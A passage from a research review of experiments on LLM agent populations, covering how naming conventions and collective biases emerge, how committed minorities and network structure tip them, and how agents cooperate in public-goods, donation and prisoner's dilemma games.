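The lean toward M then reinforces itself. If 56.3% of all choices are M, about 32% of pairings match on M and 19% match on Q. Agents repeat what has worked, so more of them choose M in the next round, and M's share of the matches grows again. In a live population the effect is probably stronger than this calculation suggests, because new players also meet agents that have played longer and already favour M.

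Nobody has explained why the model treats the two letters differently after a double failure. Ashery and colleagues found biased outcomes with two other wordings of the prompt and with pairs of random six-character strings, so the cause isn't one phrase or the letters Q and M. A version of Llama 3.1 that hadn't been trained to follow instructions also favoured one of two random strings, 63% to 37%, after a single pairing, so instruction training can't be the whole cause. That version hardly played the game, though, and chose the other string 53% of the time even after matching on the less favoured one.

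Testing one agent at a time would miss the bias. It does not appear in an agent's first move, and an observer who looked at second moves might even have predicted that Q would win.

### What changes with the size of the group

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied the same game in populations of two to tens of thousands of agents. They replaced the letters with eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman", and used Llama 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

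Flint and colleagues simulated populations this large by recording in advance the model's word probabilities for every possible memory, a shortcut that Passaro and colleagues later borrowed. A language model scores every possible next piece of text as it writes. The prompt fixes the format of the answer, so Flint and colleagues know where the chosen word will appear. They take the scores of the two allowed words at that point and convert them into probabilities. The resulting table serves as the agent's policy and has 1,365 entries, including those for the partly filled memories at the start of the game.

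In a 2025 preprint, Flint and colleagues compared the policy with live answers from Phi-4 for one pair of words and a memory of three pairings. They collected 1,000 answers for each of the 64 full memories. For four memories, the live answers differed significantly from the policy at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three such differences. They also ran live populations of several sizes for three combinations of model and word pair, and the live agents chose each word about as often as the simulated ones. Simulating agents with the policy seems sound for this game, though the memory-by-memory check covers only one model.

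Interaction could strengthen a preference that single agents already had, reverse it, or create one where they had none. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single agents had nearly the same leanings between "her" and "his" on all four models, but Phi-4 and QwQ populations mostly settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations mostly settled on "his".

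Larger groups were also more predictable. When GPT-4o populations chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" rose with the number of agents:

| Agents | Runs that ended in "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a group of three, one or two chance matches can decide which word wins before any bias in the agents' responses has an effect. In a group of 1,000, the chance matches for each word roughly cancel out, so the bias decides the outcome. The outcome became certain with just two agents when Llama chose between "short" and "tall", but only with about 10,000 when QwQ chose between "Black" and "White". An experimenter who ran only small groups could therefore conclude that either word may win, even though only one ever does in large enough groups.

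For very large populations Flint and colleagues replace the simulation with an equation. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent in state *i* ends up in state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. Then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The first term counts agents that leave state *k* when a new pairing enters their memory, and the sum counts agents that arrive in it. Unanimity on either word is a fixed point of this equation as long as an agent that remembers only that word always repeats it. The convention is stable if, after a few agents stray, their partners soon return to the common word, but it breaks down if each departure sets off more than one other.

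For most combinations of model and word pair, either only the strong word is stable, or both words are and the strong one attracts more of the possible starting points. Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more" are an exception, because neither convention is stable. When they choose between "old" and "young", one convention is unstable and the other is borderline stable. Small Llama populations still agree on these pairs, but large ones freeze in a mixture of the two words. Using the same policies, Passaro and colleagues found that none of their well-mixed populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents agreed on either pair. Every agent would have gained from agreement, so an incentive to match doesn't guarantee a convention.

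Agents in these experiments exchange only a word. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents add a brief justification, which goes into the partner's memory. Shared preferences still appeared and grew with group size. The high cost of live conversation kept the test small, and the researchers did not establish whether reversals also occur.

How much of the group each agent sees also matters. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* describes an experiment in which an agent sees everyone's current choice between two arbitrary options and then chooses again, with no memory and no instruction to agree. Most of the ten models tended to pick the more popular option. Flint and colleagues cite related work in which agents with this full view stop reaching agreement above a certain group size. When agents are paired at random, most populations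 agree at any size, and adding agents mainly makes it easier to predict which option will win.

### How many committed agents overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues measure critical mass by starting with a population in which every agent remembers only one name, then adding agents that always say the other. They count the convention as overturned when 95% of recent pairings match. For three of the models, this had to happen within 30 rounds. A population that switched more slowly would count as a failure, so the true thresholds may be lower.

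Passaro and colleagues measured critical masses in simulated populations of 10,000, with 200 runs for each minority size. They define the critical mass as the smallest share of committed agents that succeeds in at least half the runs. The table lists Ashery and colleagues' results for Q and M first, then Passaro and colleagues' results for well-mixed populations, as medians over the word pairs.

| Study | Model | Agents | Needed to overturn the strong convention | Needed to overturn the weak convention |
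|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Ashery and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Ashery and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Ashery and colleagues | Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Passaro and colleagues | GPT-4o | 10,000 | 17% | 10% |
| Passaro and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | 10,000 | 24% | 0.2% |
| Passaro and colleagues | Phi-4 | 10,000 | 29% | 26% |
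| Passaro and colleagues | QwQ-32B | 10,000 | 44% | 23% |

Passaro and colleagues summarise the earlier results as a range from 2% to 67%, depending on the model. That is accurate, but the two figures also come from different tasks, since 2% is for overturning a weak convention and 67% is for overturning a strong one. The models themselves are also hard to compare, because Llama 3 had only three runs per condition and a memory of three pairings instead of five.

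A Llama 3.1 population that starts out united on Q drifts to M without any committed agents. The payoffs should hold the convention in place, but the agents stray often enough to undo it. Llama 2 agents, by contrast, failed to switch reliably even when 15 of 24 agents were committed to Q. If the other eight uncommitted agents kept saying M, the ninth would have averaged about 48 points per pairing by saying Q and about 2 by staying with M. The 67% figure therefore measures how badly these agents follow their own incentives, and the model's trouble with counting may be part of the reason.

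All these models date from 2023 to early 2025. Tipping tests on other models, such as those in Bin Tareaf's benchmark, are a better guide to whether thresholds typically vary this much.

All the tests so far allow only two names. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) look at larger sets in *Indirect tipping*, which Passaro and colleagues cite for the finding that extra conventions open indirect routes and so change how hard it is to overturn the established one. As a made-up example, suppose that moving a population from A straight to B takes 40% committed agents, but moving it from A to C takes 10% and from C to B takes 15%. A committed group of 15% could then establish B by promoting C first, though it would be too small to do so directly. A third name could also hinder the move to B if agents that give up A settle on C and stay there. A threshold from a two-name experiment may therefore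 be too high or too low for a setting with more choices.

### The comparison with people

The usual human benchmark for the share of a group needed to overturn a convention is 25%. It comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the program paired people at random, and both typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't, and they saw only their own choice and their partner's. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began to push another.

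Each of five trials compared a group whose committed minority was below 25% with one whose minority was at least 25%. The smaller minority failed and the larger one succeeded in every trial. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. In one trial, the two groups differed by one committed person. In the groups with the smaller minorities, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. Where the minority made up 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the other participants adopted it.

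Several LLM thresholds fall near 25%, but the studies defined success differently. Centola and colleagues counted a success when more than half of the uncommitted people had switched, which is easier to reach than Ashery and colleagues' 95% of pairings. People also seemed to draw on more experience. Their choices fitted a model in which each person picks the name that would have worked best with their last 9 to 13 partners, whereas the LLM agents see only three or five pairings. In that model a longer memory raises the threshold, so a smaller committed minority should be enough to switch LLM agents that follow the same rule. This was true of GPT-4o populations but not of Phi-4 populations, and QwQ populations resisted strongly when they held the strong convention. Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to hold universally.

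They also tested each minority against the name its group had happened to choose, but did not run the reverse test, in which a minority promotes that name in a group that has settled on the alternative. It is therefore unknown whether human groups have strong and weak conventions like those of the LLM populations.

### Why these thresholds don't carry over to generosity

Nobody gains by breaking a naming convention. If everyone says Q except a 25% minority committed to M, and agents get 100 points for a match and −50 for a mismatch, an ordinary agent averages 62.5 points per pairing by saying Q and loses 12.5 by saying M. The first agents to switch are making a mistake, usually because they happened to meet several committed agents in a row. But each mistake makes M more common. Committed minorities win by causing these mistakes until more than half the population says M, at which point M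 earns more on average for everyone else.

In a simple public-goods game, an agent earns more by withholding than by contributing, however many others contribute, so generosity has no tipping point at which it becomes the more profitable choice. Committed givers might still win imitators, since LLM agents often follow a majority even when nothing rewards them for it. But imitating generosity lowers an agent's payoff in every round, and the naming game doesn't test whether agents keep copying a behaviour that leaves them worse off.

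## Experiments on networks

Agents at work rarely interact at random. A purchasing agent may deal with the same few suppliers every day, while a booking service deals with thousands of assistants. To study such patterns, researchers place agents on a network and let each one play only with its neighbours. The largest of these studies uses the naming game, which does not test generosity because the agents have nothing to give.

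Passaro and colleagues ran populations of 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents with the two-word policies that Flint and colleagues had recorded from four models. The populations differ in who can play with whom:

| Population | Neighbours per agent, with 10,000 agents |
|---|---|
| Well-mixed | All 9,999 others |
| Hub-heavy network | 4 to 100, on average 8.6 |
| Nearly even network | At least 4, on average 4.8 |
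| Even network | Exactly 4 |

At each step, the program picks one connection at random, and the two agents it joins play. Agents with many neighbours (hubs) therefore play more often than the rest. Each round has as many pairings as there are agents.

For three of the four models, agents agreed fastest in well-mixed populations and slowest on the even network. With QwQ policies and 10,000 agents, the even network took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as the well-mixed population, depending on the word pair. Most of this delay comes from each agent having only four neighbours. With 16 neighbours, no word pair took more than 1.8 times as long, and with 256 the difference almost vanished. Llama populations had no consistent order, and for three word pairs the even network was the fastest.

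The network seldom changed which word won. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached agreement, and in 40 of these the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 10,000 agents, "she" beat "he" in every well-mixed run, but "he" won 95% of runs on the even network. Likewise, "tall" won nearly all well-mixed runs, but "short" won nearly all runs on the even network. These reversals became more reliable as the population grew, so they aren't chance effects of small populations.

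### Why it matters to keep the same neighbours

With two of the word pairs, large well-mixed populations of Llama agents remain split between the two words. On the even and nearly even networks, every population agreed on a single word for one of these pairs, "old" and "young", including populations of 100,000 agents. The hub-heavy network hardly helped, and no network produced agreement on "less" or "more" in populations of 5,000 or more. In small populations, having few neighbours made agreement much faster for both pairs. With 200 agents choosing between "less" and "more", agreement took an average of 87 rounds on the even network and about 189,000 in a well-mixed population.

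Unlike an agent in a well-mixed population, an agent on a sparse network has few neighbours and keeps meeting the same ones. To separate these two effects, Passaro and colleagues ran a control in which the program redraws every connection before each pairing, while keeping each agent's number of neighbours fixed. On the even network, this makes every partner a random draw from the population, as in a well-mixed one. In the control, no population agreed on either of the two difficult pairs. Agents choosing between "African" and "White" still agreed, so redrawing connections doesn't prevent agreement in general.

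The networks therefore enabled agents to agree on "old" or "young" because they met the same partners again. Presumably, neighbours who share a word keep reinforcing it, and their agreement lasts long enough to spread. For word pairs on which agents would agree anyway, this persistence usually slows agreement. Redrawing the connections sped up agreement in 31 of the 42 combinations and slowed it in three. In the ten slowest cases, it cut the time to agreement by 45%, because small groups could no longer keep using a different word from the one spreading elsewhere.

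### Where the committed agents sit

On a network, the critical mass depends on where the committed agents sit. Passaro and colleagues repeated their tests on 10,000 agents with the committed ones in different positions. On the hub-heavy network, the median critical mass was about 3% when the committed agents were the best-connected ones, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest neighbours. The critical mass was never larger with the best-connected agents than with random placement, or with random placement than with the agents who had the fewest neighbours. On the nearly even network, where hubs are smaller, the medians were closer together, at 6%, 13% and 15% respectively.

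The number of connections accounts for nearly all of this difference. An agent with 55 neighbours plays almost 14 times as often as an agent with four. By a rough calculation from the network's degree figures, the best-connected 2.6% of agents fill about 16% of all places in pairings. A random 16% of agents fill about the same share, as do the 35% with the fewest neighbours, so in each case about one partner in six is committed. The same calculation gives about 13% for all three placements on the nearly even network. Hubs seem to matter because other agents meet them more often, not because they have special authority. An operator that limited how often any one agent interacts should therefore remove most of the advantage of capturing hubs.

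The results vary widely around the medians. In 27 conditions, the convention fell only when at least 95% of the agents were committed. Seven of these conditions required every agent to be committed, and in all seven the least connected agents were committed first. The models also differ in whether a network makes a convention easier to overturn. The next table compares the well-mixed medians from the last section with the medians for committed agents placed at random on two of the networks.

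| Model and convention | Even network | Hub-heavy network | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, strong | 12% | 15% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, weak | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| Phi-4, strong | 13% | 21% | 29% |
| Phi-4, weak | 10% | 19% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B, strong | 42% | 37% | 44% |
| QwQ-32B, weak | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1, strong | 31% | 26% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1, weak | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, and for QwQ's weak conventions, a smaller minority can overturn a convention when the network is sparser, so a well-mixed test would make these populations look safer than they are. Llama reverses the order for strong conventions, which are hardest to overturn on the even network. QwQ's strong conventions show no clear trend, and Llama's weak ones collapse with almost no minority on every network. The ranking of positions, in which hubs require the smallest minority, therefore looks much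 more general than the claim that networks weaken conventions. All four policies come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and their results are not enough to predict whether networks would weaken or strengthen a current model's conventions.

### Small networks and longer memories

A recorded policy fixes the length of an agent's memory, in this case at five pairings. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* varies that length, using live agents that run on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents choose among ten letters and remember their last two, five or ten pairings. The study uses eight networks of 16 agents. In four of them, any agent can reach any other in a few steps, and an agent's neighbours are seldom connected to each other. The other four have more tight clusters, with longer routes between them. The study calls these four "centralised", but they have no hubs, because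 every agent in all eight networks has exactly three neighbours.

A longer memory had opposite effects on how soon the two groups of networks settled:

| Memory | Matches at the end, open networks | Matches at the end, clustered networks | Pairings until settled, open | Pairings until settled, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pairings | 99.6% | 94.2% | 419 | 926 |
| 10 pairings | 85.2% | 89.1% | 615 | 190 |

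A network has "settled" when the number of letters in use has stopped changing much, even if several remain in use. Clustered networks of agents with long memories settled quickly because each cluster adopted its own letter and kept it. Agents in these networks matched in about nine pairings out of ten, so the match rate alone would not have shown that the population was still divided.

In all eight networks, agents on the bridges between clusters matched less often than the other agents. A bridge agent's neighbours use different letters, so any letter it chooses will fail to match at least one of them, and a long memory preserves the conflicting evidence. Each run ended after 1,600 pairings, or about 200 per agent, so some of the divisions might have disappeared in a longer run.

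The agents seem to choose the letter that their partners have used most often. This rule predicted their choices better than choosing the letter that had given the best payoff. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, shown 240 of the same histories, picked the same letter as Gemini about 95% of the time. This supports the rule for single decisions but is weaker evidence about populations, because slight differences in how agents respond to a history can decide which convention a population adopts, as the experiments with Q and M showed.

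### Fixed neighbours in the prisoner's dilemma

In theory, fixed networks can also help generosity spread in social dilemmas if the ratio of its benefit to its cost exceeds the number of neighbours each agent has.

A 2014 experiment with people agreed with this rule. Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) repeated it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*. Groups of 8 or 25 agents sat on a ring with two, four or six neighbours each. In every round, each agent either paid nothing or paid 10 points per neighbour, which gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points. The researchers prompted the models to pretend to be human and to collect as many points as possible.

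People cooperated more with fixed neighbours than with partners who changed, while GPT-4 agents did the opposite. GPT-4 agents still cooperated most on sparse rings where the benefit was high, and much less as the number of neighbours grew, which is roughly what the rule predicts. GPT-3.5 agents cooperated about half the time whatever the benefit or the number of neighbours, and tended to alternate between cooperating and defecting.

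A further test suggests why fixed neighbours might not have helped. Han and colleagues gave single agents four cooperating neighbours, then replaced the neighbours with defectors in stages. GPT-4 and Claude mostly cooperated at the start and almost stopped once three of the four neighbours defected. On a fixed network, conditional cooperators like these meet the same defector in every round and defect in return, whereas agents in the well-mixed condition had no record of past encounters to respond to. The study used five runs per setting on two models that are now several generations old, so its evidence is narrower than its title implies.

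In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) reused two larger networks from another human experiment. One was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other was an uneven network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. The prompt called the moves "green" and "brown" to make the prisoner's dilemma harder to recognise. They also ran a control in which the program redrew the connections every round, in the same order as in the human experiment.

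Nine open-weight models produced very different levels of cooperation on the grid. The researchers used Meta's Llama 4 for most of the later work because its average was closest to that of people. This selection explains why Llama 4 was close to the human level on the grid, but not how it responded to other networks.

| Network | Neighbours | People who cooperated | Llama 4 agents that cooperated |
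|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Fixed | 37% | 29% |
| Grid | Redrawn every round | 29% | 24% |
| Uneven | Fixed | 41% | 31% |
| Uneven | Redrawn every round | 32% | 36% |

Agents with fixed neighbours cooperated about as much on the uneven network as on the grid. Theorists had expected hubs to increase cooperation, but they did not do so among people or LLM agents. Keeping the same neighbours raised cooperation among the agents by five percentage points on the grid and lowered it by five on the uneven network. These differences may be due to chance, since the trajectories show one run per condition. Among people, cooperation was about eight points higher with fixed neighbours on both networks.

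People and agents behaved differently despite their similar averages. On the fixed grid, the share of rounds in which each player cooperated had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people and 7 among agents, so hardly any agents were as generous or as selfish as the most extreme people. The agents also reacted differently to cooperative neighbours. After defecting, agents and people on the grid responded in opposite directions to having more cooperative neighbours. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some of the fluctuations closer to the human ones but did not correct this difference in how agents responded to neighbours.

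The payoffs make this a mild test of generosity. Two cooperators earn 7 points each, two defectors earn 0 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator 0. An agent therefore gives up 3 points by cooperating with a cooperator but loses nothing by cooperating with a defector, since it would earn 0 either way. In a donor game or a public-goods game, generosity also lowers an agent's payoff when others free-ride, which is when a norm of giving is most likely to fail.

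### Generous characters at the hubs

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) reports that hubs, the few well-connected members of a network, affected cooperation. The study placed 50 agents on a network with hubs and gave each agent one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The agents ran on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They played the standard prisoner's dilemma for 20 rounds, choosing separately whether to cooperate with each neighbour. In two-player games, "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time and "thinking" types 22%.

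Qiu then assigned one type to the best-connected tenth of the agents, five in all, and left the rest random. With "ENTJ" hubs, a thinking type that the prompt describes as goal-oriented and averse to weakness, cooperation averaged 28%. With "ESFJ" hubs, whose description includes "Value harmony and cooperation", it averaged 67%. This is often the headline figure, but it compares a harmful intervention with a helpful one. With random personalities at the hubs, the average was 44%. Other random networks and larger populations gave the same order and a less regular gain:

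| Population | "ENTJ" hubs | Random hubs | "ESFJ" hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents, first network | 28% | 44% | 67% |
| 50 agents, second network | 37% | 57% | 70% |
| 50 agents, third network | 28% | 49% | 55% |
| 100 agents | 31% | 46% | 67% |
| 300 agents | 39% | 46% | 62% |

The network's average cooperation rate was 6 to 24 percentage points higher with cooperative hubs than with random ones. Some of that increase must come from the hubs' own cooperation, since the five hubs take part in a large share of all games. The rest could come from neighbours responding to them, but a network-wide average can't separate the two effects.

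It is also unclear what the neighbours would be responding to. Each agent's prompt states its opponent's personality type, so an agent may trust an "ESFJ" because of the label. Even agents with no personality of their own developed strategies that matched the stereotypes of their opponents' types. Removing an agent's record of its past games with a partner hardly changed cooperation, which suggests that reciprocity contributed little. Removing a sentence that stated how many neighbours had just cooperated had a much larger effect, reducing cooperation from about 45% to 25%.

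Qiu also concludes that shortcuts between distant parts of a network undermine cooperation, because they let defectors reach clusters of cooperators. On three random networks, cooperation was 4 to 11 percentage points lower with many shortcuts than on a regular network where each agent has four neighbours. But cooperation on the regular design itself varied by more than that, from 48% to 65% across the three. The network measurements don't fit the explanation either. The regular network had the least clustering of the four designs, and its agents were fewer steps apart than those on the network with a few shortcuts, so something other than protected clusters must have kept its cooperation highest.

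Density may explain a similar result in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026). Eight agents with a dollar each could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, and could drop or add connections after each round. Groups running on Google's Gemma 3 cooperated 19%, 47% or 76% of the time, depending on the starting network. Fardnia and colleagues attribute the highest figure to that network's random structure, but it was also the sparsest network. In their groups of mixed models, agents on the same three kinds of network began with an average of 6.3, 3.5 and 2.5 neighbours, respectively. Cooperation rose as the number of neighbours fell, as theory predicts. Mistral agents cooperated every time on all three networks.

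### Networks of observation

Changing an agent's neighbours usually changes both whom it plays with and whose behaviour it sees. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) varied only whose behaviour agents saw. Ten agents running on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model all played in one group for 20 rounds. By default, each agent read its own history and an anonymous summary of the last result. They then added links that each let one agent see another's past moves, ranging from no links to the maximum of 90.

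In the public-goods game, each token returns half a token to the agent that contributes it, so the agent loses half a token by giving. Groups earned most when agents couldn't see anyone else's contributions, and tended to earn less as the number of links rose. Agents moved towards the contributions they saw, which were mostly low. In coordination games, where copying others helps everyone, more observation helped or made no difference.

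The arrangement of links also mattered. With 40 links, the worst design had two clusters joined by a bridge. Its agents earned 13% to 33% less than those in the best design across the public-goods game, a version with a minimum total contribution, and a game about avoiding a crowded bar. Agents in each cluster seem to have settled into their own bad habits, with little correction from outside. The two coordination games showed no significant difference between designs.

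The theory that clusters protect cooperators assumes that agents copy neighbours who earn more. In this experiment, agents saw their neighbours' moves but never their payoffs, so they couldn't tell which neighbours were earning more. The result therefore applies to agents that copy common behaviour, and clusters might still protect cooperators among agents that can compare earnings. The experiment also used only one small model.

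### From naming to giving

The experiments overlap less than their shared vocabulary of hubs, clusters and neighbours suggests:

| Feature of the network | Effect in the naming game | Tests in which cooperating has a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer neighbours | Slower agreement on three of four models | More cooperation from GPT-4 in Han and colleagues and from Gemma 3 in Fardnia and colleagues |
| Fixed instead of changing neighbours | Usually slower agreement, but rescues one word pair | No gain in Han and colleagues; a small gain and a small loss in Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues |
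| Clusters | Several names survive side by side | Lower earnings when clusters limit observation, in Ilami and Heydari |
| Hubs | Cheapest place to overturn a convention | Large effect of prompted personalities in Qiu; no benefit from an uneven network in Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues |
| Critical mass by position | Measured on four models | Not measured in any of these experiments |

The effect of clusters carries over best. In both naming and contribution games, clusters preserve whatever their members already do, which does harm if the members have stopped contributing but not if they just use a different name from other clusters. Some evidence suggests that agents cooperate more when they have few neighbours, but it comes from old or small models, and in one case the networks also differed in other ways.

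A committed agent at a hub may be less effective at spreading generosity than at spreading a name. More agents see it there in either game, but only in the naming game do they earn more by matching it. If each gift is worth twice its cost, a hub that always gives to its 55 neighbours spends 55 units a round, and each neighbour receives 2. A neighbour that gives nothing back still receives its 2 units and saves the 1 unit that giving would have cost. The hub's example may persuade some neighbours to give, but its gifts reward free-riders just as much as those who do.

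A hub could withhold its gifts from free-riders if it chose separately for each neighbour, as Qiu's agents do. In the other prisoner's dilemma experiments, an agent makes one choice for all its neighbours, so it can punish a free-rider only by punishing them all. A hub has more neighbours, so a conditional cooperator there could spread defection as readily as generosity. To compare hubs in the two games properly, researchers would have to place unconditional givers at hubs, at random positions and on the periphery of the same network, hide any label that identifies them, and count only what the other agents give.

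## Public-goods and donation experiments: giving, punishment and reputation

A norm of giving needs support, since agents gain by breaking it. Free-riders may be punished, givers may gain a good reputation, or the group may agree on a limit. Researchers test these supports by running one group of LLM agents through a single game, then removing a support to see what happens. They don't replace agents between generations or plant any in the group.

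### Paying to reward and punish

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joins either a group whose members can reward and punish one another or a group whose members can't. It then divides 20 tokens between itself and its group's pot, which is multiplied by 1.6. Every agent also gets 20 tokens for a second stage, in which members of the group with sanctions can spend tokens on rewards and punishments. Each agent ends the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, and with 40 if nobody contributes.

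| Players | Mean contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishment tokens per reward token | Contributions of 5 or less | Earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
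| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% | 39.8 |

The figures for people come from the 2006 experiment that inspired the design, and the 93% is for its final rounds. The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Most rows average five runs, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort had one run each.

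Llama agents gave about as much as people but enforced giving differently. People spent more on punishment than on rewards, whereas every model spent more on rewards. The choice affects earnings because a reward moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from its target. Without punishment, average earnings would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 for every token contributed, and GPT-4o agents earned almost exactly that. By the same formula, o3-mini agents at high effort should have earned 47.5 tokens. They earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished, because punishment destroyed about 10.6 tokens per agent per round.

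Punishment is also subject to the second-order dilemma. If punishment turns one free-rider in a group of seven into a full contributor, every member receives about 4.6 tokens more in each later round, including members that spent nothing on punishing. The agents' labels change every round, so nobody can later identify those members and punish them for not punishing.

Rewards have the same weakness, since an agent can collect them without giving any, and they have to be much larger. An agent in a group of seven loses 15.4 tokens by contributing everything. To offset that loss, the other six would each have to send it about 2.6 tokens every round, and do the same for every other contributor, whereas a threat of punishment uses no tokens once everyone complies.

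Some of the models may not have needed sanctions to contribute. GPT-4o mini agents chose the group without sanctions about 41% of the time, yet they always contributed more than 5 tokens.

The free-riders explained their choices plainly. An o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons agents gave for their choices. Agents in groups where contributions collapsed appealed to game-theoretic equilibrium 32 percentage points more often than agents in groups where cooperation grew, and to free-riding 28 points more often. Agents in the cooperative groups mentioned fostering cooperation 63 points more often. The stated reasons were consistent with the agents' choices, but an explanation may justify a choice without having caused it.

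### Whether reasoning leads to free-riding

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't lead to cooperation and may impair it. But their models differ in many ways besides reasoning, and o3-mini, the only one tested at several levels of reasoning effort, doesn't fit a simple trend. Its mean contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, but free-riding was also most common at high effort. At low and medium effort, its agents mostly gave about half their tokens in every round.

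Newer experiments suggest that reasoning makes agents more responsive to incentives. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. Cooperating makes sense if a very similar player will probably make the same choice, because the likely outcomes are then mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Similarity scores were much less effective in a public-goods game with more than two players.

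*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge. In its donation game, no pair meets twice, and agents are prompted to pursue their own long-term reward. Without gossip, only the recipient learns what the donor did. With gossip, the recipient broadcasts a message about the donor to everyone, in one of five tones, which makes indirect reciprocity possible.

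Zhu and colleagues prove that self-interested agents can sustain giving in the version with gossip, provided that the game has no fixed end and agents value the future enough. If a reward in the next round is worth *γ* times as much as one now, the condition is *γ* ≥ *c*/*b*, where *c* is again the cost of a gift to its donor and *b* the benefit to its recipient. Without gossip, or with a known last round, refusing every time is the only equilibrium that survives backward reasoning. The experiments set *γ* at 0.99:

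| Model | Donations without gossip | Donations with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 gives the cleanest comparison because it ran with reasoning both on and off. With gossip, it gave slightly more when reasoning was on. Zhu and colleagues also count Kimi K2 and Qwen3 as reasoning models, but they used the "Instruct" versions, which normally answer without a long reasoning stage. When the game had a known last round, the models in the reasoning group mostly refused to give even with gossip, while some of the other models kept giving.

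Differences between the two games help explain the studies' apparently conflicting conclusions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues change the agents' labels every round, so a contributor can't build a reputation, and agents can escape sanctions by choosing the group without them. Free-riding therefore makes sense for a self-interested agent, even though a group of free-riders ends up poor. In Zhu and colleagues' game, gossip makes giving worthwhile, and agents that reason about their interests give.

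Incentives don't explain every failure to cooperate, though. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied tasks in which agents lose nothing by helping, and some models still withheld help. The researchers classified 8,807 private thoughts that agents wrote before acting. The weaker cooperators often treated information as something to bargain with, even though sharing it unconditionally was the best strategy there. So reasoning can also lead an agent to mistake a shared task for a negotiation. Reasoning alone no longer looks like a reliable predictor of free-riding, and an agent's belief about whether giving will benefit it is a better one.

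### What agents lose without gossip or reputation

In Zhu and colleagues' full system, each agent reads its own past encounters, its earlier reflections on them and every public message. Removing the messages lowered giving by 52 to 100 percentage points, depending on the model. Each agent was a donor only four times, so the runs show that gossip can start cooperation but provide little evidence about whether it lasts.

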